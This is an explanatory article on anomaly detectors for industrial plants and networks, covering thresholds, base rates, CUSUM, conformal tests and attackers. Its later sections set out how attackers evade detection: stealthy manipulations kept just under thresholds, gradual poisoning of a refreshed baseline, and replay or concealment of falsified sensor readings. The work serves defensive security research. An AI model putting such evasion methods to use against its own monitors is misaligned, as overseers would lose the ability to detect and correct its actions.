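# Anomaly detection under attack when one manipulation disturbs the rest of the system

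## What an anomaly detector decides, and what an attacker can change

Anomaly detection means watching a system for departures from its normal behaviour. Operators of power grids, chemical plants, water networks and computer networks use it because they cannot list in advance everything that may go wrong. Researchers also apply it to groups of AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence and pass work to one another. A *detector* is a rule that scores how abnormal the observed behaviour is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

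The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature detection, which searches for patterns already recorded as hostile. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares the two strategies for computer security. Signature detection finds familiar attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones. Anomaly detection can find an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags other unusual events.

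Anomaly detection is harder in real systems because an attacker can study the detector and choose actions that it will score as normal. The parts of a system also influence one another, so a disturbance in one part spreads and makes untouched components look abnormal too.

### A chain of three units

A system of three units in a row, each driving the next, illustrates these difficulties. The units could be stages of a chemical process or programs. The operator reads one number from each unit at every interval.

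- Unit 1 varies around a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.
- Unit 2 equals 0.8 times unit 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- Unit 3 equals 0.5 times unit 2, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean. All the variation follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The noise terms average zero and are independent of each other and of unit 1.

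The normal means are 10 for unit 1, 0.8 × 10 = 8 for unit 2, and 0.5 × 8 = 4 for unit 3. We compute the standard deviations from the variances (squared standard deviations), because variances add when independent quantities are summed. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant.

- Variance of unit 2: 0.8² × 1² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the standard deviation is 0.82.
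- Variance of unit 3: 0.5² × 0.68 + 0.2² = 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, so the standard deviation is 0.46.

The values 1, 0.82 and 0.46 are *marginal* standard deviations, which measure how much each unit varies, ignoring the others. Most of the variation in the later units comes from upstream. For example, unit 1 accounts for 0.64 of unit 2's variance of 0.68, or about 94%.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

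To score a reading, a detector needs a baseline, a model of normal behaviour that predicts what the reading should be. The difference between the observed and predicted values is the *residual*. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on remotely controlled physical processes, gives a general form of the decision, in which the detector computes some function of the residuals and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

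For unit 1, the simplest score is the distance from 10 in standard deviations, so a reading of 12.4 scores 2.4. Any threshold on this score allows two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, when normal behaviour passes the threshold, and a *missed attack*, when an attack stays below it. Suppose the detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, and an attacker raises unit 1's mean from 10 to 13 without changing its spread. The normal distribution then gives these rates.

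| Threshold (standard deviations) | Normal intervals that raise an alarm | False alarms per day | Attacked intervals that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | about 131 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.27% | about 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.006% | about 0.2 | 16% |

No threshold in the table is good in both respects. A detector can do better by accumulating evidence over several intervals, at the price of a *detection delay*, the time between the start of an attack and the alarm. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, illustrate this with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The detector keeps a running total S and at each interval k adds a quantity z that averages below zero in normal operation. It never lets the total fall below zero:

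S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k))

For unit 1, let z be the reading minus 10.5. In normal operation, z averages −0.5 and the total keeps dropping back to zero. If an attacker holds unit 1 at an average of 12, z averages 1.5. Without noise, the total then passes a threshold of 3 at the third interval and a threshold of 6 at the fifth. The higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but gives the attacker two more intervals to do damage.

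To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and they report the area under it, the *AUC*. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves this equality. The idea is that when the threshold is the score of a normal case, the height of the curve is the share of attacked cases that score higher. Averaging this height over all normal cases gives both the area and the probability.

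### Why most alarms can be false

AUC leaves out how rare attacks are. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals, and suppose that one interval in 10,000 contains an attack. A million intervals then contain 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 intervals produce 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,098 alarms in all, 99 are attacks, which is just under 1%. As a formula, by Bayes' theorem:

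P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

Axelsson illustrated the same calculation with a medical test for a rare disease, then applied it to a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but its false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. The false alarm rate therefore affects the share of real alarms far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson also cited research on plant operators which suggested that people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

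The AUC does not depend on the share of cases that are positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares two data sets drawn from the same score distributions, one with 50% positive cases and the other with 1%, and their ROC curves coincide. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls as positive cases become rarer. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a test with a detection rate of 68% and a false alarm rate of 4% has a precision of 94.4% when half the cases are positive and 47.2% when 5% are.

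When a detector processes a large volume of data, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than analysts can examine. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) worked from a published figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, roughly 120 million packets an hour. With false alarms on 0.37% of packets, a rate he thought might be optimistic, the detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need some 37,000 analysts. Erbacher acknowledges that scoring packets one at a time is an unfavourable case, and a detector that scores whole sessions makes fewer decisions. Still, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large monitoring centre where only about 0.01%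 of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Researchers define "false alarm rate" differently, so published figures need careful reading. Here it means the share of normal intervals that raise an alarm. Erbacher found that some papers use it for the share of alarms that are false, and others for the share of attacks missed. In the calculation above, the rate is 1% under the first definition and 99% under the second.

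A practical remedy is to set a budget of false alarms that staff can handle and measure how many attacks the detector catches within it. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, uses a budget of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. He compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real sodium facility. Detectors that ranked well on one tended to rank well on the other, but their alarm rates did not carry over. An operator who copies a threshold from a simulator therefore has little assurance of how many alarms it will produce at the plant.

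The medical comparison is also limited because an attacker, unlike a disease, can choose actions that the detector is likely to miss. The 99% in the calculation applies to the attacks used to test the detector, and may be far too high for an attack designed to avoid the detector.

### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Claims about a detector's security mean little unless they specify the attacker. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes attackers by their knowledge of the system, the data they can read and the data they can change.

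An attacker who can change a system's readings can't necessarily change what the system does. Suppose an attacker changes only the number that unit 1 reports, from 10 to 13. Unit 1 still runs at 10, so unit 2 stays near 8. If the attacker instead changes the command that drives unit 1, so that it runs at 13, unit 2 climbs to about 10.4 and unit 3 to about 5.2. The difference is smaller when an automatic controller acts on the readings, because a false reading then leads to a wrong command, which changes the process itself.

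Whether an attacker can hide an attack also depends on how many channels they control. Anand and colleagues give the example of a motor that reports both speed and torque. An attacker who falsifies only the speed may leave a pair of values that the motor could not produce, so they must falsify the torque too. In their example of a standard 14-bus power grid model, an attacker needs control of two more actuators to completely hide an attack on one generator, and six more to hide an attack on another.

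Some attackers can also influence the data from which the detector learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists control of training data among an attacker's capabilities. A detector that keeps updating its model of normal data is exposed to this even after deployment. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes an attacker who feeds in values just within the accepted range until the detector shifts its threshold, then carries out an attack that would previously have raised an alarm.

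Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can at most submit inputs and observe the results; white-box attackers, who know the model and its training data in full; and grey-box attackers, who fall in between. Much of the research on control systems assumes full knowledge, including the exact threshold. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption lets researchers test a defence against the worst case.

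An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the detector works and chooses actions accordingly. Many evaluations test weaker attackers. Blakely ranks his simulated attackers by how much they know about the plant, from each instrument's usual range to the physics that links the instruments, and states that none of them optimises an attack against the detector.

Anand and colleagues distinguish two aims an attacker may have, which are to cause as much damage as possible without raising an alarm and to remain hidden while compromising as few components as possible. An attack with the first aim, which keeps the detector's scores within its thresholds, is a *stealthy attack*. In their example of seven linked water tanks, the operator measures the level only in tank 1, although the level that matters is in tank 6. The attacker tampers with the flow that feeds tanks 1 and 2. A tenth of the injected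 disturbance enters tank 1 and the rest enters tank 2, which feeds tank 6. The score at tank 1 stays below the threshold while the level in tank 6 moves well away from where it should be.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) treats the choice of detection threshold as a trade-off, because a higher threshold makes false alarms less frequent but lets a hidden attacker do more harm.

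### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means only that a score passed a threshold. The operator still has to find out whether anything is abnormal, where the disturbance began and whether someone caused it deliberately. The chain illustrates three terms that are useful for these questions. A *direct effect* is the change in the component that the attacker manipulates, such as the rise of unit 1 from 10 to 13. A *secondary effect* is a change that the manipulated component causes in one the attacker did not touch, such as the resulting rise of 2.4 in unit 2. A *genuine anomaly* is an unusual event with no attacker behind it, such as a faulty valve that raises unit 1 to 13.

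The base-rate calculation concerns whether anything is abnormal at all. *Localisation*, finding the component where a disturbance began, is a separate problem because several alarms may have a single cause. Zohrevand and Glässer note that dependent measurements can react to the same event after different delays. Three alarms along the chain may therefore all come from one disturbance at unit 1, and the first unit to raise an alarm is not necessarily where the disturbance began.

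Intent is even harder to establish from the readings. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the alerts of a working security operations centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, whose title names three kinds of alarm. An attempt may be deliberate and still fail. A benign trigger is an alert that fires correctly on something the organisation already knows about and tolerates, such as an outdated program it cannot yet replace. In the chain, a faulty valve and an attacker that each bring unit 1 to 13 can produce identical readings in all three units. A detector that uses only those readings cannot distinguish the two cases, however low its error rates.

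## Detectors that compare behaviour with a fixed baseline

A *fixed baseline* is a model of normal behaviour that is learned or specified before deployment and does not change afterwards. Its design does not account for an attacker. For unit 1 in the chain, the baseline could be its mean of 10 and standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the detector raises an alarm for readings above 13 or below 7, however long it has been running.

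The baseline is *refreshed* if the operator re-estimates the model from recent data, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the operator recalculates unit 1's mean every week and the latest value is 11. The upper alarm limit has moved from 13 to 14, although the threshold is still 3 standard deviations.

### Forms of baseline

A *marginal baseline* compares each component with its own usual range. For example, a detector can record a histogram of each sensor's normal values and give high anomaly scores to readings that fall in sparsely filled bins.

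Marginal ranges ignore the relations between components. If unit 1 reads 12 and unit 2 reads 8, both lie within two standard deviations of their means. But when unit 1 is at 12, unit 2 should be near 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. Its reading is 1.6 too low, which is 8 times the standard deviation of its noise. A *conditional baseline* compares each component with the value expected given the other components or the situation, so it gives unit 2 a score of 8. Designers often build one by regression, predicting each component from the others and scoring the residual. Some also choose the thresholds by working out how an attacker would respond, which makes the detector attack-aware.

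A reconstruction detector scores all the readings together. It compresses them into fewer numbers, expands those numbers back into readings and measures how far the result is from the original. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with linear relations. The three units in the chain normally rise and fall together, so one direction accounts for about 97% of the variation, and PCA can reduce the three readings to a position along that direction. It reconstructs the readings 12, 8 and 4 as about 11.1, 8.9 and 4.5. The error is 1.36, against a typical error of 0.25 in normal operation. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses and expands data in the same way but can also learn curved relations. It trains on normal data, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar data badly.

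Detectors based on prediction or reconstruction can miss changes that checks on each unit's range catch. If an attacker drives unit 1 to 13 and the other units follow to 10.4 and 5.2, the usual relations between the units still hold, so the PCA reconstruction error stays below 0.1.

A *conformal test* can use any of these scores. It sets the alarm limit from normal examples and assumes no particular distribution. The operator keeps back n normal examples, the *calibration set*, and computes a p-value for each new reading:

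p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration examples score at least as high as the new reading, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a detector with a limit of 1% raises an alarm. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) set out the method's attractive guarantee that a normal reading has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm, however poor the model behind the scores. A normal reading is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and the new normal readings come independently from the same distribution. The calibration set must also be large enough for an alarm to be possible. With 40 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/41, or 2.4%, so a detector with a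 limit of 2% can never raise an alarm.

The guarantee concerns the share of normal readings that raise an alarm. To limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a whole batch of m readings. The procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the target rate, and flags the k readings with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 readings and a target of 10%, the detector can flag 100 readings if the hundredth-smallest p-value is 1% or lower. At most about 10 normal readings would have p-values that low by chance, which is a tenth of the 100 flagged.

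### Accumulating small deviations

Detectors can use any of these baselines to score one interval at a time, but a small, lasting change may never produce a high score in any single interval. CUSUM, which keeps a running total that never falls below zero, is designed to detect such changes. In the terms of *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, from the documentation for the statistics program JMP, it accumulates only deviations beyond a *reference value* and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a *decision interval*.

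In this example, unit 1 has a mean of 10 and a reference value of 0.5, so each time interval adds z, the reading minus 10.5, to the running sum. The decision interval is 4. From the fourth time interval, an attacker raises unit 1's mean to 11.4.

| Interval | Reading | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 (attack begins) | 11.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
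| 5 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 (alarm) |

No reading in the table lies more than 2.1 standard deviations from 10. A threshold of 3 on single readings would catch only about 5% of intervals under this attack, whereas CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth interval. The detector keeps a second total for deviations below the mean, to catch falls as well as rises.

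CUSUM also accumulates harmless changes. If pump wear moves unit 1's normal mean to 10.7, z averages 0.2, and the total reaches 4 after about 20 intervals, or ten minutes at one decision every 30 seconds.

### The case for a fixed baseline

Normal data are usually plentiful, while examples of attacks are scarce. A detector that learns only normal behaviour needs no attack examples for training and may still catch a new kind of attack. The method suits industrial plants in particular because their processes are repetitive and their measurements change together.

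In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors trained on normal data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant built for security research. After cleaning, the dataset held 449,919 samples of 44 measurements, and about 12% of the samples came from attack periods. The table gives the results for eight of the detectors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and 1 is perfect. The last column concerns contaminated training data.

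| Detector | What it scores | F1, clean training data | Attack cases missed | Largest loss of F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 successive samples | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around a sample, relative to its neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one sample | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
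| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| PCA | Reconstruction from linear relations | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each measurement by itself | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to separate a sample from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

Trained only on clean data with no attacks, these detectors caught between 58% and 86% of attack cases. This supports the case for fixed baselines, but Ozbek and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector the best F1 on labelled data that included attacks. Operators with no attack examples would have to set the threshold from the false alarm rate they could tolerate, and their detectors might do worse.

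The case also rests on three premises: the training data are clean, normal behaviour does not drift, and attacks look different from normal behaviour.

### Contaminated training data

Attack data can enter a "normal" archive by accident, for example when someone mislabels the start of an attack or carelessly merges two exports. An attacker who can edit the archive could also add it. Ozbek and colleagues simulated this by adding attack samples to the training data, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the normal samples. They chose either random samples or those closest to the average normal state.

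Adding 1% attack samples to the archive at random reduced the F1 of the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40 and of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to 0.34. The sequence autoencoder, the best on clean data, fell to 0.44. Detectors that compare a sample with individual training samples are fragile because a new attack can go undetected if it resembles just a few attack samples in the archive. Histograms, PCA and the isolation forest summarise the whole data set, so a few bad samples have little effect on them. A ranking on clean data is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector when the archive may contain attacks.

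Adding random noise to normal samples had almost no effect, but the noise was only 15% of each measurement's standard deviation. The study is also lenient because it covers one plant, keeps the data for choosing thresholds clean, and does not optimise the added samples to do the most harm.

### Masking and swamping

Contamination can cause two opposite errors. *Masking* occurs when some outliers make others look normal. In the conformal example, a reading had a p-value of 0.5% because 4 of 999 calibration examples scored at least as high. If the calibration set also contains ten undetected attacks that score at least as high as the reading, the p-value rises to 15/1,010, or about 1.5%, and the detector with a 1% limit no longer raises an alarm.

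Bashari and colleagues measured this loss on six image data sets, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. When 5% of the calibration examples were outliers, the actual false alarm rate was 0.4%. Removing those outliers from the calibration set let the same detector catch nearly twice as many outliers in the test data.

Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of calibration examples also removes unusual but normal ones, and the false alarm rate rose to 3.6%. Having a person check the 50 highest-scoring examples and delete only the true outliers kept the rate at 0.8% and raised detections by 79% over the uncleaned set. This approach relies on the contaminating outliers scoring high. If an attacker plants examples that score low, the false alarm rate can exceed its target.

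*Swamping* occurs when outliers make normal points look abnormal. Suppose bad data pull the estimated mean of unit 1 from 10 to 11.5, while the standard deviation stays at 1. A normal reading of 8.3, which should score 1.7, now scores 3.2 and raises an alarm. The same shift masks an attack at 14, whose score falls from 4 to 2.5. An operator may see more alarms and still miss the attack.

Zohrevand and Glässer link masking and swamping to wrong assumptions about the number of anomalies. A detector that expects only a few isolated anomalies is prone to masking when many occur together, and one that expects too many is prone to swamping.

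### Drift and planted data

Normal behaviour changes as equipment wears, customers alter their habits and staff install new software. If unit 1's normal mean drifts from 10 to 11 and the baseline stays at 10, false alarms at a threshold of 3 rise from about 8 a day to about 66. Some attacks also become harder to detect. An attack that lowers unit 1 by 3 would raise an alarm in half of all intervals before the drift, but in only 16% after it.

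Refreshing the baseline is one remedy, but it lets an attacker influence the baseline. Suppose the detector moves its mean 1% of the way towards the latest reading after every interval without an alarm. An attacker falsifies the readings to keep them 2.5 above the current mean, just inside the threshold. The mean rises by 0.025 at each interval and reaches 14 after 160 intervals, or 80 minutes. A reading of 14 then scores 0, although it would have scored 4 at the start.

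Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied this kind of attack on neural networks that retrain on new plant data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports algorithms that could poison an autoencoder retrained during operation, but only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On the SWaT data, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. These results cover only particular algorithms and one kind of detector, and a better algorithm might succeed.

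The attacker's share of the new data also matters. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that scores each point by its distance from the centre of the normal data and keeps updating that centre. They proved that an unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively. With suitable outside constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, the attacker's gain has a strict upper bound.

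The example of unit 1 suggests why. If the attacker supplies only a tenth of the readings and the rest average 10, the mean stops moving when the attacker's readings and the others pull on it equally. If d is the distance it has moved, then 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.9 × d, so d is about 0.28, and an attack at 14 still scores about 3.7. A cap on the attacker's share of readings is plausible on a network with many users, but it offers little protection when an attacker controls a sensor completely and so supplies all of its readings.

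Another defence is to look for the drift that poisoning causes. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) developed such checks for three common detectors, including the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM. The checks could identify an attack in progress, but they made the detectors worse at their ordinary task. Genuine drift and planted drift can look alike, so it is hard to flag planted drift without also flagging genuine drift.

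An operator has to choose between a fixed baseline that becomes outdated and an updated one that an attacker may be able to shift. If the baseline has to be updated, the operator can limit how far each update shifts it and keep a copy of the original for comparison.

### Attacks that look common

A detector that flags rare behaviour will miss attacks made of common behaviour. *State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection* (Cao, Panichella and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in records of network connections. Many harmless connections are rare and cause false alarms, while malicious ones often resemble common traffic and get low anomaly scores.

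SEQUENT, a detector by Cao and colleagues, learns a state machine from harmless traffic. This is a diagram of states in which each new connection leads from one state to the next. Each state stands for a type of traffic, and SEQUENT learns from the training data how often to expect it. During operation, SEQUENT keeps this model fixed, counts visits to each state and raises an alarm when a state receives many more visits than expected. It therefore raises an alarm for a flood of ordinary-looking connections but not for rare, harmless ones that occur at their usual rate. SEQUENT performed better on three public data sets than the existing unsupervised methods that Cao and colleagues compared it with. They acknowledge that normal traffic can also raise alarms when it becomes more frequent, such as during a surge in demand.

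Zohrevand and Glässer note that detectors that rely on rarity normally work well when anomalies make up 1–10% of the data, but may fail during a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests and can account for more than 30%. When attacks produce many similar records, these form a dense cluster, and a detector that looks for isolated points can classify the cluster as normal. These failures can occur even if the attacker doesn't know the baseline or try to stay inside it.

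### Attacks on the conformal guarantee

The conformal guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the normal cases under test. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who alters some of these cases to make them raise alarms and push the share of false alarms above its limit.

The main target was AdaDetect, which trains a classifier to separate known normal examples from a mixture of calibration and test cases, then applies the conformal test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The detector had 5,000 normal examples, 1,000 of them for calibration. It tested 1,000 cases, 900 of them normal, with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

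The stronger attacker in the study knows the data, the true labels and the detector's settings. The more realistic one sees only the test cases and the detector's decision on each. It trains a substitute model on those decisions and picks unflagged cases close to the alarm limit. It then uses a search algorithm to look for the smallest change to each case that makes the substitute model flag it.

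The table gives the false discovery rates for the realistic attacker on four real data sets. For the attack on 200 cases, the ranges cover two search algorithms. The column for 10 cases uses only one of them.

| Data set | No attack | 10 cases altered | 200 cases altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 8% | 10% | 56–64% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 1% | 9% | 66–70% |
| Network connections | 4% | 9% | 45–67% |
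| Mammography | 4% | 7% | 45–57% |

The attack also worked when the attacker's model was a different type from the detector's, with rates of 50–67%. Zhang and colleagues then adapted it to an older conformal method that trains only on normal examples, and the rates rose from 8–10% to 41–69%.

They also proved an upper bound for the fully informed attacker. With m test cases, of which m₀ are normal, a altered cases and R alarms, the false discovery rate is at most

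α(m₀ − a)/m + a × E[1/max(R, 1)]

where E denotes the average over repeated samples. The first term covers the normal cases that the attacker left alone, for which the original guarantee survives. The second counts every altered case as a false alarm. If the attacker alters 200 cases and the detector always raises 300 alarms, the bound is 0.1 × 0.7 + 200/300, or about 74%.

On all four data sets, the detection rate rose under the 200-case attack, partly because some of the unflagged cases that the attacker altered were real anomalies. The results therefore do not show that the attacker can hide anomalies. The danger is that analysts waste time on false alarms or stop trusting the detector. The attacker needs considerable access, since 200 cases are a fifth of the batch, and altering only 10 kept the rate of false alarms within its target. Whether all the extra alarms are false is debatable.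 The study counts an alarm on an altered transaction as false because the transaction was originally normal, but a bank might well want to know that someone had changed it.

### Different decisions from the same detector

A detector may give a different answer when it runs again on the same data. In *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*, Ahmed and Neamtiu studied attackers who can only retry. They ran 68,190 experiments on 55 data sets, using four algorithms in three toolkits (Scikit-learn, R and Matlab), and counted the points whose classification changed.

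Rerunning the isolation forest in Scikit-learn changed some of its decisions on all but one of the data sets. With default settings, a single rerun reclassified an average of 4.4% of correctly flagged outliers as normal. On the worst data set, 70% of the outliers were classified as normal in at least one of 50 reruns. The algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of the data, so a borderline point may be flagged in one run and not in another. More trees and larger samples reduced the average to 1.4%. Using fewer trees and smaller samples to halve the running time raised it to 5.7%, and an operator may switch to such faster settings under heavy load.

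Changing toolkits had larger effects. When Ahmed and Neamtiu moved the isolation forest from Scikit-learn to R, an average of 17.6% of correctly flagged outliers were relabelled as normal. Moving the one-class SVM from Scikit-learn to Matlab changed the labels of 83%. For the local outlier factor, less than 1% of labels changed on average, whichever toolkits they compared. Toolkits have different default settings and define the alarm limit differently, so an operator who switches should match the settings and test both versions on the same data.

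The isolation forest's performance did not drop in the contamination tests on the water plant, but its decisions vary between reruns. The local outlier factor makes the same decisions on each rerun, but it was among the detectors that contamination damaged most. Resistance to contamination and repeatability therefore need to be tested separately.

The rerun results apply to systems that refit the model each time they start. An operator can avoid changes between runs by saving the fitted model, its threshold and the software version, and loading the same copy after every restart. Borderline cases then get the same decision each time, although that decision may still be wrong.

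## What an attacker who knows the baseline can still do

An attacker who knows the saved model and its threshold can work out beforehand which actions will raise an alarm, and then choose the most damaging of the others. Researchers write this choice as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise D(a), subject to s(k) ≤ η at every interval k

Here, a is the sequence of manipulations, D(a) is the damage they do, s(k) is the detector's score at interval k, and η is the threshold. If the detector computes several scores, each adds a constraint. A stealthy attack is a solution to this problem, or the closest the attacker can get to one.

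### How far a stealthy attack can move the chain

Suppose the detector predicts unit 2 as 0.8 times unit 1 and scores the residual, which has a standard deviation of 0.2. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, unit 2 can lie up to 0.6 from its predicted value without an alarm. An attacker who controls unit 2 can hold it 0.6 above the prediction, which raises unit 3 by half as much, or 0.3. Unit 3's own residual does not change, because the detector predicts unit 3 from the actual value of unit 2. The attacker needs precise control, because adding 0.6 on top of the ordinary noise would push the residual over the threshold in about half of all intervals.

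Now suppose that damage is the shift in unit 3, and the detector also compares unit 1 with its mean and unit 3 with half of unit 2, again with a threshold of 3.

| Unit the attacker controls | Largest change without an alarm | Shift in unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Unit 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All three | All of the above | 2.1 |

The attacker has the most room to manipulate unit 1 because its normal variation is large and the later units follow it. The combined shift of 2.1 equals 4.6 of unit 3's marginal standard deviations, so a marginal check on unit 3 with a limit of three standard deviations would reduce the shift to about 1.4 (3 × 0.46).

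A detector that accumulates evidence limits the attacker to much smaller shifts. If CUSUM monitors unit 2's residual with a reference value of 0.5 standard deviations and a decision interval of 4, an attack held at 3 standard deviations adds 2.5 to the running sum each interval and raises an alarm in the second interval. To stay hidden indefinitely, the attacker must keep the average residual at or below 0.5 standard deviations. That allows a lasting shift of only 0.1 in unit 2 and 0.05 in unit 3, a sixth of what the single-interval threshold allowed.

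Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, proposed comparing detectors by how much damage an attacker can do without being detected. For each detector, they plot the greatest such damage against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors produce false alarms equally often, the better one allows less damage. AUC doesn't measure this damage, because it depends on how many attacks a detector ranks as abnormal and ignores what the missed ones do.

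An attack that raises no alarms can still be noticed, because a detector normally raises some false ones. With a threshold of 3 and a decision every 30 seconds, one unit raises about 8 false alarms on a normal day, and the probability of a day with none is about 1 in 2,400. An operator who counts alarms could notice that they have stopped. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes these zero-alarm attacks from *hidden attacks*, which raise alarms at the detector's usual false alarm rate. A hidden attack keeps the alarm count normal, and in the few intervals when it raises an alarm, the threshold no longer limits the size of the manipulation.

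### Concealing a disturbance in an industrial plant

An attacker may already have disturbed a plant's process and want only to hide the result. This reverses the optimisation problem, because the damage is now fixed and the attacker falsifies readings to make the anomaly score as low as possible. Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied this problem in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), using an autoencoder trained on normal readings from water distribution systems. One data set, BATADAL, comes from a simulated network with 43 variables, and the other, WADI, from a working testbed with 82 sensors.

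The comparison covers three attackers. The replay attacker sends old normal readings in place of the current ones. The white-box attacker knows the detector's model and thresholds and searches for changes that lower the reconstruction error. The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The table gives the detection rate during attacks, measured over time steps.

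| Attacker | Readings controlled | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | All | 0% | 7% |
| White-box | All | 14% | 7% |
| Black-box | All | 14% | 31% |
| Replay | Those of one controller | 36% | 64% |
| White-box | Those of one controller | 34% | 12% |
| Black-box | Those of one controller | 34% | 36% |

When attackers controlled every reading, replaying old data worked at least as well as the white-box attack, which used full knowledge of the model. In Erba and colleagues' tests on BATADAL, however, replaying fewer than about 40 of the 43 sensors raised more alarms than no concealment. The old readings no longer matched the current ones around them, just as a reading of 8 at unit 2 is abnormal when unit 1 stands at 12. The white-box attacker took these relations into account and needed to falsify only 4 of the 82 sensors on WADI.

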